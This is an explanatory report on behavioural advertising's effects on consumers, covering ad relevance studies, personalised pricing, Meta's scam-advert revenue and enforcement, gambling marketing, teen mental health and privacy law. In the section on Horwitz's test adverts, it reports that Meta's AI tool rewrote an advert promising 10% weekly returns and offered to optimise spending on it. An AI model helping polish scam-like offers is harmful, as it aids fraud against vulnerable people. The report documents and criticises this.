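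The 10% difference between similar products is harder to interpret because the advertised ones may have been better. Participants rated them slightly higher for quality. *Platform Recommendation and Competition in Search Markets* (2026) proves that when a platform gives more weight to quality in its rankings, consumers can benefit even as the average price they pay goes up.

Suppose half of all buyers choose a basic product at $10 and half choose a better one at $20, so the average price paid is $15. The platform then makes the better product easier to find. Competition cuts the prices to $9 and $18, but four-fifths of buyers now choose the better product. The average price paid rises to $16.20, even though both products now cost less.

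Participants' intention to buy was below the neutral point of the scale for the advertised products, the search results and the random products. They found the advertised products more relevant to their needs than the random ones, but about as relevant as the search results.

That last comparison is biased against the adverts, because the research assistants based each search on the product in the advert. If an advert for a foam roller introduces someone to foam rollers, that discovery also counts in favour of the search result. The study can therefore test whether the advert was the best offer of its kind, but not whether it showed people something they wouldn't have thought to look for.

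*Behavioral Advertising and Consumer Welfare* (Schnadower Mustri, Adjerid and Acquisti, 2024) reports a second study, run a year later with 490 people. The advertised products were more relevant to participants than random products, but the difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for what participants had already searched for. The adverts seem mostly to have followed interests that people already had. The researchers also estimated from participants' answers that people would be better off with the search results than with the advertised products.

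Both studies measured what people intended to buy, not what they bought or whether they were still pleased with it later. They also left out the effort of searching, which adverts are supposed to reduce. Both covered display adverts on desktop computers, so the results may not apply to Instagram, where the platform has far more data about each person.

Researchers have also used ad-blockers to study how adverts affect purchases. Schnadower Mustri and colleagues describe a laboratory experiment by Frik and colleagues in which blocking adverts made little difference to how well people shopped. The adverts in that experiment were based on search terms, not past behaviour. In an observational study by Todri, people spent less after they installed an ad-blocker, especially on brands that were new to them. Adverts therefore seem to lead people to try new brands, but the fall in spending could mean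 that people missed products they would have liked or avoided ones they would have regretted.

Researchers could test this more directly by switching off personalisation for a random group and, some months later, asking that group and a control group which of their purchases they would make again.

### Prices set for one person

Behavioural data could help a seller charge each person a different price. Suppose a pack of socks costs the seller $10 to supply, Ana would pay up to $24 for it, and Ben would pay up to $18. If the seller has to charge everyone the same price, it earns the most at $18, making $16 and leaving Ana $6 better off. With personal offers, it can charge Ana just under $24 and Ben just under $18. It then earns almost $22, and Ana loses nearly all of her gain.

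Personal prices can also help people. If Ana would pay up to $30, the seller's best single price is $30, and Ben doesn't buy any socks. With personal offers, Ana pays about the same as before and Ben can afford a pack.

Jean-Pierre Dubé and Sanjog Misra measured the gains and losses from personalised pricing in a field experiment with the recruitment website ZipRecruiter, published in 2023. Personalised prices raised expected profit by 19% compared with the best single price and reduced customers' total gains. More than 60% of customers still benefited, because the losses fell on a minority who paid much more. The customers were businesses, so households might respond differently.

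How often online shops personalise prices is unclear. In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) reported that companies selling pricing tools could draw on a person's location, browsing and even mouse movements, but they did not show how common this is. Schnadower Mustri and colleagues had several testers open the same advert links on different computers, and the prices were always the same. A shop could still send different people different links, or hide a personal price in a discount code.

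Data can affect prices even when sellers don't personalise their offers. *How Do Digital Advertising Auctions Impact Product Prices?* (2023) models a platform that manages sellers' campaigns and ties their prices on the platform to what they charge elsewhere. In the model, this arrangement earns the platform the most and matches people with suitable products, but it also gives sellers a reason to raise their prices elsewhere. People who never use the platform would then also pay more.

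### What people would accept to give up Facebook

Since 2013 Facebook has randomly assigned 0.5% of its users to see no adverts in their main feed, and each stays in that group for as long as they use Facebook. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used this arrangement to test whether adverts make the service less valuable to users.

In spring 2022 researchers asked 53,083 users in 13 countries whether they would deactivate their accounts for a month in return for a randomly chosen amount between $5 and $100. Some of those who agreed later received a real offer, which gave people a reason to answer honestly. The researchers then estimated the amount at which half of each group would accept.

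The typical user who saw no adverts valued Facebook at $31.95 a month, compared with $31.04 for the typical user who did. The 91-cent difference was not statistically significant. The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $3.18 a month, which implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly $2.20 on either side of the estimate. The results are therefore compatible with adverts reducing Facebook's value to the typical user by about $3 a month, or increasing it by a little over $1.

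That range is small compared with $31, but not compared with advertising revenue, which for Meta is now nearly $6 a month for each daily user of its apps. The experiment could have missed a loss to users of about half that amount, though the comparison is rough because the years and the apps differ.

The result is good evidence that most people don't mind the adverts in their feed very much, or that they find them useful enough to make up for the annoyance. It is weaker evidence about targeting, because the experiment compared adverts with no adverts, not with untargeted ones. The experiment also measured the effect of one person no longer seeing adverts while everyone else still did, not the effect of Facebook dropping adverts altogether, which would change products, prices and Facebook itself.

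People's valuations of Facebook also leave out many of the effects of what they buy. Someone who regrets buying a mattress may blame the mattress company and value Facebook as much as before. The valuations largely leave out privacy too, because Facebook still recorded what people did when they saw no adverts. Anyone who had left Facebook for good because of adverts couldn't take part.

Four of the seven researchers worked at Meta, and a fifth had worked there during the research. People without adverts were also more likely to complete the survey (3.1% of those who saw the invitation, compared with 2.4% among people with adverts), so the two groups of respondents may have differed in other ways.

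The experiment offers some support for the argument about free services, since the typical user wanted about five times as much to give up Facebook for a month as Meta now earns from showing someone adverts. But part of that value comes from everyone else being there. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found that American students wanted payment to leave TikTok or Instagram on their own, but on average would pay for everyone at their university to leave together.

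It is also unclear how much these services depend on behavioural data. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues found in 2022 that about a third of the apps in Google's app store disappeared after the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, took effect. But Schnadower Mustri and colleagues cite one study that found no significant effect of GDPR on the quantity or quality of what European news sites published, and another that found Apple's limits on tracking had only a negligible and temporary effect on the apps available for iPhones.

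### Tracking limits and fraud

Since April 2021, Apple has required iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking a person across other companies' apps and websites. Bian, Pagel and colleagues (2023), in *Consumer Surveillance and Financial Fraud*, treated the change as a natural experiment. It affected iPhones but not Android phones, so any effect on fraud should be larger in places where more people own iPhones.

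The study found that fraud complaints fell significantly, especially those about the misuse of personal information, and that they fell more in areas dominated by companies with risky data practices. According to the digital rights group EFF, the original version of the paper found that a 10% rise in the share of Apple users in a ZIP code was associated with roughly 3% fewer complaints about financial fraud.

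This is some of the only evidence that links tracking to financial loss rather than discomfort. However, iPhone ownership isn't random. Owners are richer on average, and many things besides tracking changed in 2021, when pandemic-related fraud was common. Complaint data also leave out victims who never report what happened.

The study doesn't isolate the role of adverts either. Fraud could have fallen because criminals had less stolen or traded data, because they could target their adverts less accurately, or both.

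### Why an ad auction suits fraudsters

Suppose an honest shop sells a coat for $40 that costs $30 to make and deliver. It can afford to spend up to $10 on advertising for each sale. A fake shop advertises the same coat for $40 and never sends it, so it can spend almost $40. If each showing of the advert has a 2% chance of leading to a purchase, the honest shop can bid at most $0.20 per showing and the fake one nearly $0.80. The fake shop wins the auction unless the platform detects the fraud.

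A fake shop can also report its "sales" to the platform, just as an honest shop does. Each report looks like any other conversion, so it helps the ad-serving model find more victims.

Late in 2024, Meta's staff projected that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from adverts for scams and banned goods. The banned goods include illegal gambling and banned medical products, so not all of the projected revenue was from fraud. The Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz revealed the projection in November 2025, drawing on internal documents from the previous four years. His articles appear in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*.

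The staff also estimated that Meta's apps showed people 15 billion "higher risk" scam adverts a day, or about four for each user. "Higher risk" meant that the adverts had clear signs of fraud. These adverts brought in about $7 billion a year, or roughly $1.28 per thousand showings. At that price, a fraudster who takes $1,000 from each victim needs one victim for every 780,000 showings to cover the cost of the adverts.

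Meta banned an advertiser only when its automated systems estimated at least a 95% chance of fraud. If those estimates are accurate, nine out of ten advertisers rated at 90% are fraudsters, and the rule let all of them keep advertising. In effect, the rule treated banning one legitimate business as being as harmful as leaving 19 fraudsters in place. Small advertisers could collect at least eight flags for financial fraud before Meta blocked them, and some of the biggest spenders collected more than 500.

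Meta made suspected fraudsters below the threshold pay more to win an auction, a policy it called "penalty bids". Reuters didn't publish the exact formula, but the coat example shows how such a penalty might work. If Meta counts only half of the fake shop's bid, showing the fake shop's advert is worth nearly $0.40, which still beats the honest shop's $0.20. To win, the fake shop now has to pay $0.40 instead of $0.20, so Meta earns twice as much from that showing. But a fraudster who bid less than $20 for each sale would lose the auction, and the honest shop's advert would appear instead. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said that in tests the policy reduced scam reports and slightly lowered advertising revenue.

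Personalisation then sends the remaining scams to the people most likely to respond. According to Meta's documents, people who click on a scam advert are likely to see more, because the system tries to match adverts to their interests. A click on a fake investment scheme raises the predicted chance of a click on the next one, so the system does the most damage to people who have already found a scam convincing.

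Horwitz also tested the system by placing adverts in which he asked people whether they wanted to earn 10% a week on their money, which compounds to a return of more than 14,000% over a year. Meta's AI tool suggested ten alternative versions, including one that began "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?", and offered to test them all and spend his money on the best performers. He declined, and his original adverts reached more than 20,000 people and brought in more than three dozen enquiries. He told each person who replied that he was a reporter.

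### How much Meta could have prevented

Meta's staff tried several measures that reduced scam advertising. Scams and other banned content made up about 19% of the company's advertising revenue from China early in 2024. A dedicated team cut this share to 9% in the second half of the year. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%. Stone said that the team was always meant to be temporary, and that Mark Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts against scams everywhere.

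In the first half of 2025, Meta barred the team that vetted suspicious advertisers from taking actions that would cost the company more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million, according to Reuters. Stone said this figure came from a revenue projection and wasn't a hard limit. Meta also estimated in internal documents that verifying every advertiser's identity would cost about $2 billion, plus up to 4.8% of revenue from advertisers it would have to block. It decided not to do this unless the law required it.

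One document from November 2024 compared Meta's possible fines with its income from scam adverts. Meta expected penalties of up to $1 billion, but it earned $3.5 billion every six months from the scam adverts that carried the most legal risk. Stone denied that the company acts only when regulators force it to.

Meta said the documents "present a selective view" of its work. Stone called the 10% estimate rough and said it was too high because it included many legitimate adverts, but he declined to give a corrected figure. He said user reports of scam adverts had fallen by 58% over 18 months and that Meta had removed more than 134 million scam adverts in 2025.

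Those numbers show activity, and the fall in reports probably reflects some real progress. But a count of removed adverts doesn't measure how many remain, and people can only report the scams they recognise. Meta's targets are a better measure. It planned to cut the share of its revenue from scams and banned goods from 10.1% in 2024 to 7.3% by the end of 2025, 6% by the end of 2026 and 5.8% in 2027. Even if Meta meets these targets, the share will still be more than half its 2024 level.

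### Regulators and courts in 2026

The strongest official response came on 3 December 2026 from the European Commission, the EU's executive. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) states that millions of scam adverts on Facebook and Instagram had generated billions of views in the EU. The Act requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create, and the Commission's preliminary view is that Meta did neither properly. It believes Meta failed, among other things, to put in place measures to detect fake accounts that post scam adverts in large numbers, and gave users poor tools for reporting them.

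The Commission wants Meta to find out who is behind its adverts, for example by verifying advertisers, and to share warnings with banks. Meta can still contest the findings. If the Commission confirms them, it can fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue. Meta's revenue for 2025 was above $200 billion, so the maximum fine would be more than $12 billion. A fine near that maximum would exceed the $7 billion a year that Meta was earning from the riskiest scam adverts, whereas Meta's staff had found in 2024 that the revenue was larger than the likely fines.

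Meta "firmly" rejected the findings, according to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026). The company said that in the past year it had removed 159 million scam adverts and 16 million accounts linked to criminal scams. It also said it verifies advertisers and uses AI to detect adverts that impersonate celebrities. The European consumer group BEUC welcomed the findings but said that other large platforms had the same problem.

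In the United States, the main legal question is whether Meta is responsible for what its advertisers publish. Section 230, a 1996 law, protects websites from most liability for content that other people create. The Consumer Federation of America, which is suing Meta over scam adverts, argued in July that the law doesn't give the company the sweeping immunity it wants (MediaPost, *Consumer Federation Battles Meta Over Scam Ads*, 2026).

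In two later lawsuits, the plaintiffs go further and accuse Meta of helping to make the adverts. Three people from Florida, Georgia and Illinois who said they had lost money to cryptocurrency scams brought a class action in September, alleging that Meta actively helped to create, place and target the adverts (Kitson, 2026, *Meta sued over crypto fraud*). Rhode Island sued in October, alleging that Meta profited from scam adverts and helped to create them (Stanciuc, 2026, *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads*).

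These allegations matter because Section 230 doesn't protect a company from liability for content it helped develop. A tool that only delivers an advertiser's words is easier to defend than one that suggests new wording, as Meta's did for Horwitz. The allegations are unproven, and a court could decide that software that rewrites text at an advertiser's request is still a neutral tool.

### Who bears the losses

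Fraudsters as a group presumably take in at least as much as they spend on adverts. If so, the $7 billion a year that Meta earned from the riskiest adverts is a rough lower limit on what victims lost through them. Spread over all of Meta's daily users, that is about $2 each a year, or 16 cents a month. The Facebook experiment could reliably detect only differences at least about 20 times larger.

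Victims lose different amounts, but if the average loss were $5,000, $7 billion would mean 1.4 million victims a year, or about one user in 2,600. The experiment compared medians, and losses this rare would barely move a median, however large they were. Its finding that adverts make little difference to the typical user could therefore be correct even if adverts ruin some people.

Average gains can also hide such losses. Suppose adverts are worth $12 a year to 999 people out of a thousand, because they find things they like, and the other person loses $5,000 to a scam. The average gain is still about $7 per person. Few people would accept this as a fair exchange. A platform could remove most of the loss and keep the gain, because the other 999 people don't need to see scams to find products they like.

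Where people live also affects how much they lose. Taiwan made platforms verify all advertisers, and its government says investment scam adverts have since fallen by 96%. However, Taiwan introduced other measures at the same time, including its own AI system for scanning adverts, and in Meta's tests the immediate effect of verification in Taiwan and Singapore was no more than 29%. When Meta blocked an unverified advertiser in Taiwan, its system also showed that advertiser's adverts more often in other countries, and Meta's staff recognised that the harm would move there.

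The people who answered Horwitz's test adverts lived in places without such rules. One of them, a man in Gastonia, North Carolina, saw the offer of 10% a week while he was "up all night looking for work".

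## Mental health and people at particular risk

Nobody had picked out the man in Gastonia for being tired or out of work, but worried people may respond more than others to an offer like the one he saw.

Targeted adverts could harm people at particular risk by promoting harmful products, such as gambling, to those most likely to buy them, or by exploiting a low mood or poor body image. Platforms also earn money from every advert they show, which gives them a reason to build apps that are hard to put down. Each of these claims needs its own evidence. A lawsuit about app design, for example, provides little evidence about whether adverts make teenagers unhappy.

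### The gambler who sued Sky Betting

A House of Lords committee reported in 2020 that the British gambling industry made 60% of its profits from the 5% of gamblers who had a gambling problem or were at risk of one. On those figures, each of them brought in, on average, about 28 times as much profit as each other customer. A bookmaker that trains a model to find its most valuable customers will therefore find many people with a gambling problem, even if it isn't looking for them.

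A man known in court as RTM sued the companies behind Sky Betting and Gaming over how they had profiled him. UK Human Rights Blog's *Gambling with Consent* (2025) notes that he called himself a "recovering online gambling addict" and that his claim covered roughly 2017 and 2018. He argued that they had unlawfully placed cookies on his devices, processed his data and sent him targeted marketing, and that he had gambled and lost more as a result.

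According to Computer Weekly's report of the trial evidence, the bookmaker Sky Betting kept about 500 behavioural data points on each customer and updated them in real time. Other companies supplied more data points, including 19,000 from a firm called Iovation. Decision Marketing's *High Court rules against 'parasitic' online ad profiling* reports that the marketing team used the data to build "propensity models", which predict what a customer will do next. The gambler's lawyer said customers' labels included their favourite time of day for gambling and whether they were "high value".

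The High Court ruled for RTM in January 2025. The judge accepted that he had taken deliberate steps that looked like consent, but found that his gambling problem had compromised his ability to choose freely. This made everything Sky Betting had done with his data over the period unlawful.

In *RTM v Bonne Terre Ltd* (2026), the Court of Appeal set that ruling aside in April and sent the case back to the High Court. The judges held that the test of consent is objective. A company must show that the customer did something that signified agreement, and that the agreement was freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. It doesn't have to show what was in his mind. His vulnerability is irrelevant, and so is whether the company knew he was a problem gambler.

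The Court of Appeal also held that the trial judge wasn't entitled to find that Sky Betting had used cookies to send him personalised marketing, and that profiling him for marketing wasn't necessarily unlawful. (The UK's data protection regulator had reprimanded the company in September 2024 for placing cookies unlawfully, according to the law firm Slaughter and May.)

Both rulings depended on consent, so neither settles whether the marketing made him lose more money. Under current law, an addicted customer who clicks "accept" can count as having consented, like anyone else. The case also differs from the Instagram sock advert because Sky Betting used its own records to write to its own customers, and no platform chose who saw the message.

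### What gambling marketing does to people who bet

Rockloff, Browne and colleagues (2026), in *Direct gambling marketing, direct harm*, tested the effect of bookmakers' direct messages on 227 Australians who regularly bet on sport or races. They asked a random group to opt out of emails, texts, notifications and calls from every bookmaker they used, and to send proof. The rest kept receiving them. Both groups answered a survey every two days for two weeks that included questions about ten possible harms, such as feeling distressed about their betting.

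| Average per person | Kept receiving messages | Opted out | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bets over two weeks | 12.5 | 9.6 | −23% |
| Spending over two weeks (Australian dollars) | 185.50 | 113.40 | −39% |
| Harms reported per survey | 0.77 | 0.25 | −67% |

There is good reason to doubt that a few unsubscribe requests had effects this large. The researchers excluded 151 people, about six in ten of those assigned to opt out, because they never sent proof that they had done so. People who took the trouble to unsubscribe from every bookmaker and send in the confirmations may already have wanted to bet less.

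By a rough calculation, if the people left out would have spent an average of $231 over the two weeks, 25% more than the control group, the messages might have had no effect on spending, and the whole difference would come from who remained. A gap that wide would be surprising, since the two groups had similar scores on a problem-gambling questionnaire beforehand. But fewer of those who opted out had been betting on races every week (59%, against 70%). The participants also reported their own betting, and the researchers hadn't registered their analysis in advance.

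Gambling Research Australia (2024) found, in 4,020 observations of bettors, that people placed more bets, spent more and reported more harm with each additional message they received. It concluded that the messages directly cause the increase. That conclusion is too strong for such data because bookmakers may send more offers to people who already bet heavily, a possibility Rockloff and colleagues raise about earlier studies.

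Adverts seen around sport are harder to study than messages because there is no record of which ones a person saw. *What is the impact of sports‐related gambling advertising on gambling behaviour?* (McGrane, Pryce and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 22 studies covering both kinds of marketing. Greater exposure was generally associated with more betting, and seven studies suggested a stronger effect on people at higher risk. The studies measured such different things that the reviewers couldn't combine their results into one effect size.

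Some of the results do not link adverts to more gambling. In two of the Australian studies, people who saw more adverts did less of certain kinds of betting during a game. In two studies of teenagers, a link between adverts and gambling was no longer statistically significant after the researchers allowed for other differences between the teenagers.

Many of these studies rely on gamblers' own accounts of their behaviour. *The impact of gambling advertising on gambling severity* cites one in which 46% of 131 people with a gambling disorder said that adverts had triggered them to gamble. People can be wrong about why they did something, and adverts are easy to blame. Still, someone trying to stop gambling is well placed to notice what set off a craving.

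Marketing probably increases betting among some people who already have a gambling problem. It is much less clear how much an ad-serving model adds to this effect by choosing who sees a gambling advert. Rockloff and colleagues compared larger and smaller amounts of marketing, but did not compare targeted with untargeted marketing.

The evidence on alcohol has a similar gap. All 12 long-term studies that David Jernigan and colleagues reviewed in 2017 found that young people with more exposure to alcohol marketing drank more later. But teenagers who are already curious about drinking may notice such marketing more, and much of it was on television or branded merchandise. Diet adverts are also a concern, because an extreme diet is dangerous for someone with an eating disorder, and the people most likely to respond may be those who already dislike their bodies.

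### Facebook and teenagers' moods

In 2017 the newspaper *The Australian* obtained a confidential document that two of Facebook's Australian executives had prepared for an advertiser. According to the document, Facebook could tell when teenagers felt "stressed", "defeated" or "useless". Facebook first apologised and promised to investigate, then called the newspaper's account misleading and said that it offered no tools for targeting people by their emotional state. It said that a researcher had used anonymous, aggregated data to help marketers understand how people express themselves, and that nobody had used the analysis to target adverts.

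Sarah Wynn-Williams, who worked on policy at Facebook from 2011 to 2017, disputes this. In April 2025 she told a US Senate subcommittee that the company could identify when 13- to 17-year-olds felt "worthless or helpless or like a failure" and shared this with advertisers (India TV, 2025). In one of her examples, a girl deletes a selfie, and advertisers might see this as a good moment to sell her a beauty product (TechBriefly, 2025).

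In written answers to senators (*Questions for the Record for Sarah Wynn-Williams*), Wynn-Williams (2025) described emotional targeting as widespread throughout her years at Meta. She stated that the company systematically identified teenagers in a fragile state and sold access to them. She couldn't recall its top executives showing concern for those teenagers, though they did worry about the public finding out.

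Meta called her testimony "divorced from reality and riddled with false claims", according to Dataconomy (2025). The same article describes an internal chat in which a Facebook policy director asked about research into young mothers' emotional states. A colleague confirmed it and joked about "apparently morally bankrupt colleagues".

Wynn-Williams is most convincing on what Facebook studied and how its leaders talked, because she was there. Her evidence for the claim about targeting is weaker. She cites marketing research from 2016 on how brands could "tap into emotions", and a patent application for inferring personality traits, including emotional stability. Neither document shows that anyone aimed an advert at a teenager because she was sad. Companies patent many things they never build, and emotional stability is a lasting trait rather than a mood.

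Facebook's denial also leaves open the possibility that a company offers no tool for targeting sadness but runs an ad-serving model that has much the same effect. Without any label for a girl's mood, the model can still learn when girls like her respond to beauty adverts.

It is uncertain how well a platform's records reveal a person's mood. In 2018 Johannes Eichstaedt and colleagues used the Facebook posts of 683 hospital patients to identify those whose medical records later showed a diagnosis of depression. Their model had an AUC of 0.69, which is well above chance but far too low to diagnose anyone. It also used the words in the posts, which behavioural metadata does not include.

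### Tests of adverts aimed at teenagers

Outsiders have mostly tested what advertisers could do, which is easier than finding out what teenagers see. In 2021 the campaign group Reset Australia found that Facebook's tools let advertisers target 13- to 17-year-olds interested in alcohol, gambling or extreme weight loss. The Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog, submitted adverts promoting pill parties and anorexia to the same age group. Facebook approved the adverts, and the watchdog cancelled them before anyone saw them.

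Later that year Facebook stopped advertisers from targeting under-18s by interest. In 2023 Meta said it would use only age and location to choose adverts for them. If the system works that way, a deleted selfie should no longer affect which advert a 15-year-old girl sees, provided Meta knows her real age, which her account may misstate. Companies can also exploit doubt about age. The *Financial Times* reported in 2024 that Google had helped Meta advertise Instagram to teenagers on YouTube by targeting users of "unknown" age, a group Google knew leaned towards under-18s.

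A better audit would collect the adverts shown on volunteers' phones over several weeks, along with a short daily mood report. Researchers could then check whether diet and beauty adverts become more common on days when volunteers report low mood.

Personalised adverts might not make anyone feel worse. But in 2008, Sara Grabe and colleagues pooled 77 studies and found that exposure to thin models in the media had a small to moderate association with greater body dissatisfaction among women. Many of the experiments measured women's feelings only shortly after exposure, so they don't show what years of personalised adverts would do.

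Ordinary posts may matter more than adverts. In October 2025, Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz described an internal Meta study of 1,149 teenagers on Instagram. For teenagers who often felt bad about their bodies after using it, 10.5% of the posts they saw focused on bodies or disordered eating, compared with 3.3% for the others. Meta's researchers couldn't tell whether the posts made the teenagers unhappy or whether unhappy teenagers lingered on such posts, which could lead the feed to show them more.

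### The revenue from longer use

A platform that sells adverts earns more when people stay longer. If a feed shows one advert a minute and advertisers pay $5 per thousand showings, an extra half-hour of scrolling earns the platform 15 cents. An extra half-hour a day from 100 million people earns it $15 million a day. Targeting strengthens this incentive, because an advert that sells for twice the price makes each extra minute worth twice as much. Untargeted adverts also create the incentive, as television companies have known for decades, and so do sales of upgrades in games.

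Dozens of US states sued Meta in 2023, alleging that it had designed features of Instagram and Facebook that drove compulsive use by children and teenagers, and had misled the public about the risks. PBS reports that they also accused Meta of routinely collecting data on children under 13 without their parents' consent.

The trial opened in Oakland, California, on 18 August 2026. Eight days later Meta settled with more than 50 attorneys general from US states, territories and the District of Columbia. Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing (Bansal and Hendrix, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, 2026). The judge approved the deal the same day (MLex, *Meta settlement with US states over addictive algorithms gets judge's approval*, 2026). Lawsuits by individuals and school districts continue.

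Meta will pay the states up to $17.1 billion over ten years. Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) puts the total at about $18 billion, which seems to include a separate agreement with Texas that AEI's *Meta's Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026) also counts. About $12.7 billion of the $18 billion is certain. Meta owes the other $5.3 billion only if YouTube and TikTok adopt a one-hour daily limit, a night-time block and age checks, and each pays a matching sum.

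The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the settlement's main terms. By default, under-18s are limited to two hours a day and blocked between midnight and 6 a.m. Only a parent can lift either limit. If other platforms accept similar terms, the daily limit falls to one hour and the block runs from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. Meta also has to mute notifications during school hours, hide like counts, remove cosmetic-surgery filters and offer teenagers a feed that isn't personalised. Meta says the time limits don't apply to direct messages and that teenagers will be able to switch off autoplay.

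An independent auditor will have access to Meta's staff, systems and raw data. The auditor's recommendations aren't binding, but Meta must draw up a plan to correct any serious weakness. One expert quoted by Bansal and Hendrix expects that the states will have to keep the audit reports confidential, which would leave parents and outside researchers without the data.

Neither California's list of settlement terms nor Meta's includes any limit on adverts or on the data used to choose them. The option of an unpersonalised feed applies to posts. Kopp (2026), of the campaign group the Center for Digital Democracy, sees the lack of such limits as the settlement's main failing in *Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine*. She argues that Meta still has a reason to hold young people's attention because it sells that attention. She puts the settlement's cost of $1.7 billion a year at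 roughly ten days of Meta's profit. It is also about two and a half days of the company's advertising revenue. The privacy group EPIC agrees that more will be needed to deal with Meta's data practices.

The settlement should still reduce advertising to teenagers a little, since a teenager limited to two hours of scrolling sees fewer adverts than one who scrolls for four. Kopp's ten-day figure doesn't include the revenue Meta will lose from the reduced scrolling time.

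The case was much more about the design of the apps than the targeting of adverts. It is relevant here because Meta earns advertising revenue from the time that the design keeps people on the apps. Because Meta settled, the jury never decided whether the features had harmed anyone. Even a finding against the company would not have shown that targeted adverts caused the harm.

### Advertising and life satisfaction

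Some economists suspect that advertising lowers wellbeing across whole populations by making people want things they don't have. *Advertising as a Major Source of Human Dissatisfaction* (Michel, Sovinsky, Proto and Oswald, 2019) compared advertising spending with life satisfaction in 27 European countries between 1980 and 2011, using surveys of roughly 900,000 people. After a country's advertising rose, people there tended to report lower life satisfaction. The paper estimates that doubling advertising would lower satisfaction by about 3%, roughly a third of the drop associated with unemployment.

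This evidence is weaker than the size of the survey makes it look. Advertising spending is a single number for each country in each year, so 27 countries over 32 years provide at most 864 separate values, however many people answered the survey. Michel and colleagues allowed for unemployment and national income, but something else that changed in the same years could explain the pattern. For example, companies advertise more in a boom, and if people become less satisfied when the boom ends, the earlier advertising will appear to have caused the drop.

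The data also stops in 2011, when television and newspapers still carried most adverts. If the link is causal, it concerns advertising in general, and personalised adverts could be better or worse. An advert for something a person already needs might create less envy than a television advert for a luxury car, but personalisation might also show people the products they find hardest to resist.

### Separating adverts from the feed

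Experiments on social media have the opposite problem, because they change too much at once. Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid Americans to deactivate Facebook or Instagram for six weeks before the 2020 election. Emotional state improved by 0.06 standard deviations among those who left Facebook and 0.04 among those who left Instagram, compared with people who left for only a week. The larger improvement would move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. But people who leave Instagram lose their friends' posts, strangers' posts and the adverts together, so we can't tell from this result which of the three had been lowering their mood.

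Facebook's early history suggests that social media can harm mental health without adverts. Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin studied its college-by-college rollout in the United States between 2004 and 2006 and found that students' mental health worsened by about 0.085 standard deviations after it reached their college. Facebook carried few adverts then and had no personalised feed. As a possible explanation, the researchers found signs that students were comparing themselves unfavourably with one another.

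To separate the effect of adverts from that of the feed, a platform would have to vary the two independently. It could randomly give each volunteer either personalised adverts or none, and either a personalised feed or a chronological one, then ask about mood, sleep and body image over several months. Comparing volunteers who had the same type of feed, with and without adverts, would show the effect of the adverts. Adding a group who see adverts chosen without personal data would show how much of that effect comes from targeting. The platform should also record how long people spend on the app, since removing adverts might lead them to stay longer.

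The four basic groups would need about 20,000 people in total for an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one for Instagram. Testing whether adverts do more damage in a personalised feed than in a chronological one would take about 80,000 people if the difference were equally small.

Meta already runs part of this experiment by keeping adverts out of the main feed for a random group of Facebook users. It could ask those users and users who do see adverts the same questions about how they feel.

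An average over all users could miss the people who suffer most, as it does with scam adverts. A trial would have to recruit people with a gambling problem or an eating disorder, and stop showing gambling or diet adverts to a random half of them. Participants wouldn't have to opt out themselves, as they did in Rockloff and colleagues' trial, so nobody would be excluded for failing to send a screenshot.

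## Laws and technical limits on ad targeting

A platform that can withhold gambling adverts from half of a group of problem gamblers for an experiment can also withhold them from the whole group, but few laws require it to. Most rules on ad targeting restrict the data the system can use or let people refuse targeting, and only a few concern what the system is built to maximise.

The loan advert that reached a man at one in the morning, a few days before payday, was truthful and labelled, and nobody chose the timing. A rule would therefore have to be fairly specific to stop it.

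### Limits on the data

Under GDPR, a company needs a legal ground for using personal data, and for personalised adverts that is usually consent. People can also object to the use of their data for direct marketing, and the company must then stop, whatever its reasons for using the data. Tanya O'Carroll, a British campaigner, had to sue Meta to enforce this right under the UK's version of the law. She sued in 2022, and Meta settled in March 2025, agreeing to stop using her data to target adverts at her.

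Apple's tracking prompt takes much less effort. If iPhone users refuse to let an app track them, the phone withholds its advertising identifier, so the app can't use it to link them to what they do elsewhere. Meta's finance chief told investors in February 2022 that the change would cost the company about $10 billion that year. Fraud complaints seem to have fallen after Apple introduced the prompt.

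The United States has no general federal privacy law. Federal rules cover particular groups and kinds of data, and the main one for advertising requires a parent's consent before a website collects data from a child under 13. About twenty states have broader laws, most of which let people opt out of targeted advertising. From January 2027, California will require web browsers to offer a setting that automatically sends this opt-out to every site. Maryland bans targeted adverts to anyone a company knows, or should know, is under 18.

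But the state laws generally define targeted advertising as the use of data from other companies' websites and apps, so adverts based on what someone did within the company's own services don't count. Apple's prompt has the same gap. If the man with the loan advert opted out, Instagram might no longer receive data about his visit to a page on overdraft fees, but it would still have data showing that he scrolls late at night towards the end of each month.

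### Paying to avoid personalised adverts

Meta has tried several legal grounds for personalised adverts in Europe. It first argued that they were part of its contract with users, until Ireland's data protection regulator rejected this and fined it €390 million in January 2023. Meta then relied on its "legitimate interests". In July 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that those interests could not justify personalised adverts without consent, but said that a company could offer an equivalent service to people who refuse, "if necessary for an appropriate fee".

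That November, Meta gave users in the EU a choice between accepting personalised adverts and paying €9.99 a month (€12.99 on a phone) to see none. The consumer group BEUC (2026) and 19 of its members complained to consumer authorities the same month. The objection is that consent must be freely given, and few people will pay a monthly fee for something they have always had for nothing.

A year later Meta cut the price and added a free option with "less personalised" adverts. These rely mainly on what the person views in the current session, along with their age, gender and location. Some can't be skipped for a few seconds, which makes the private option more annoying.

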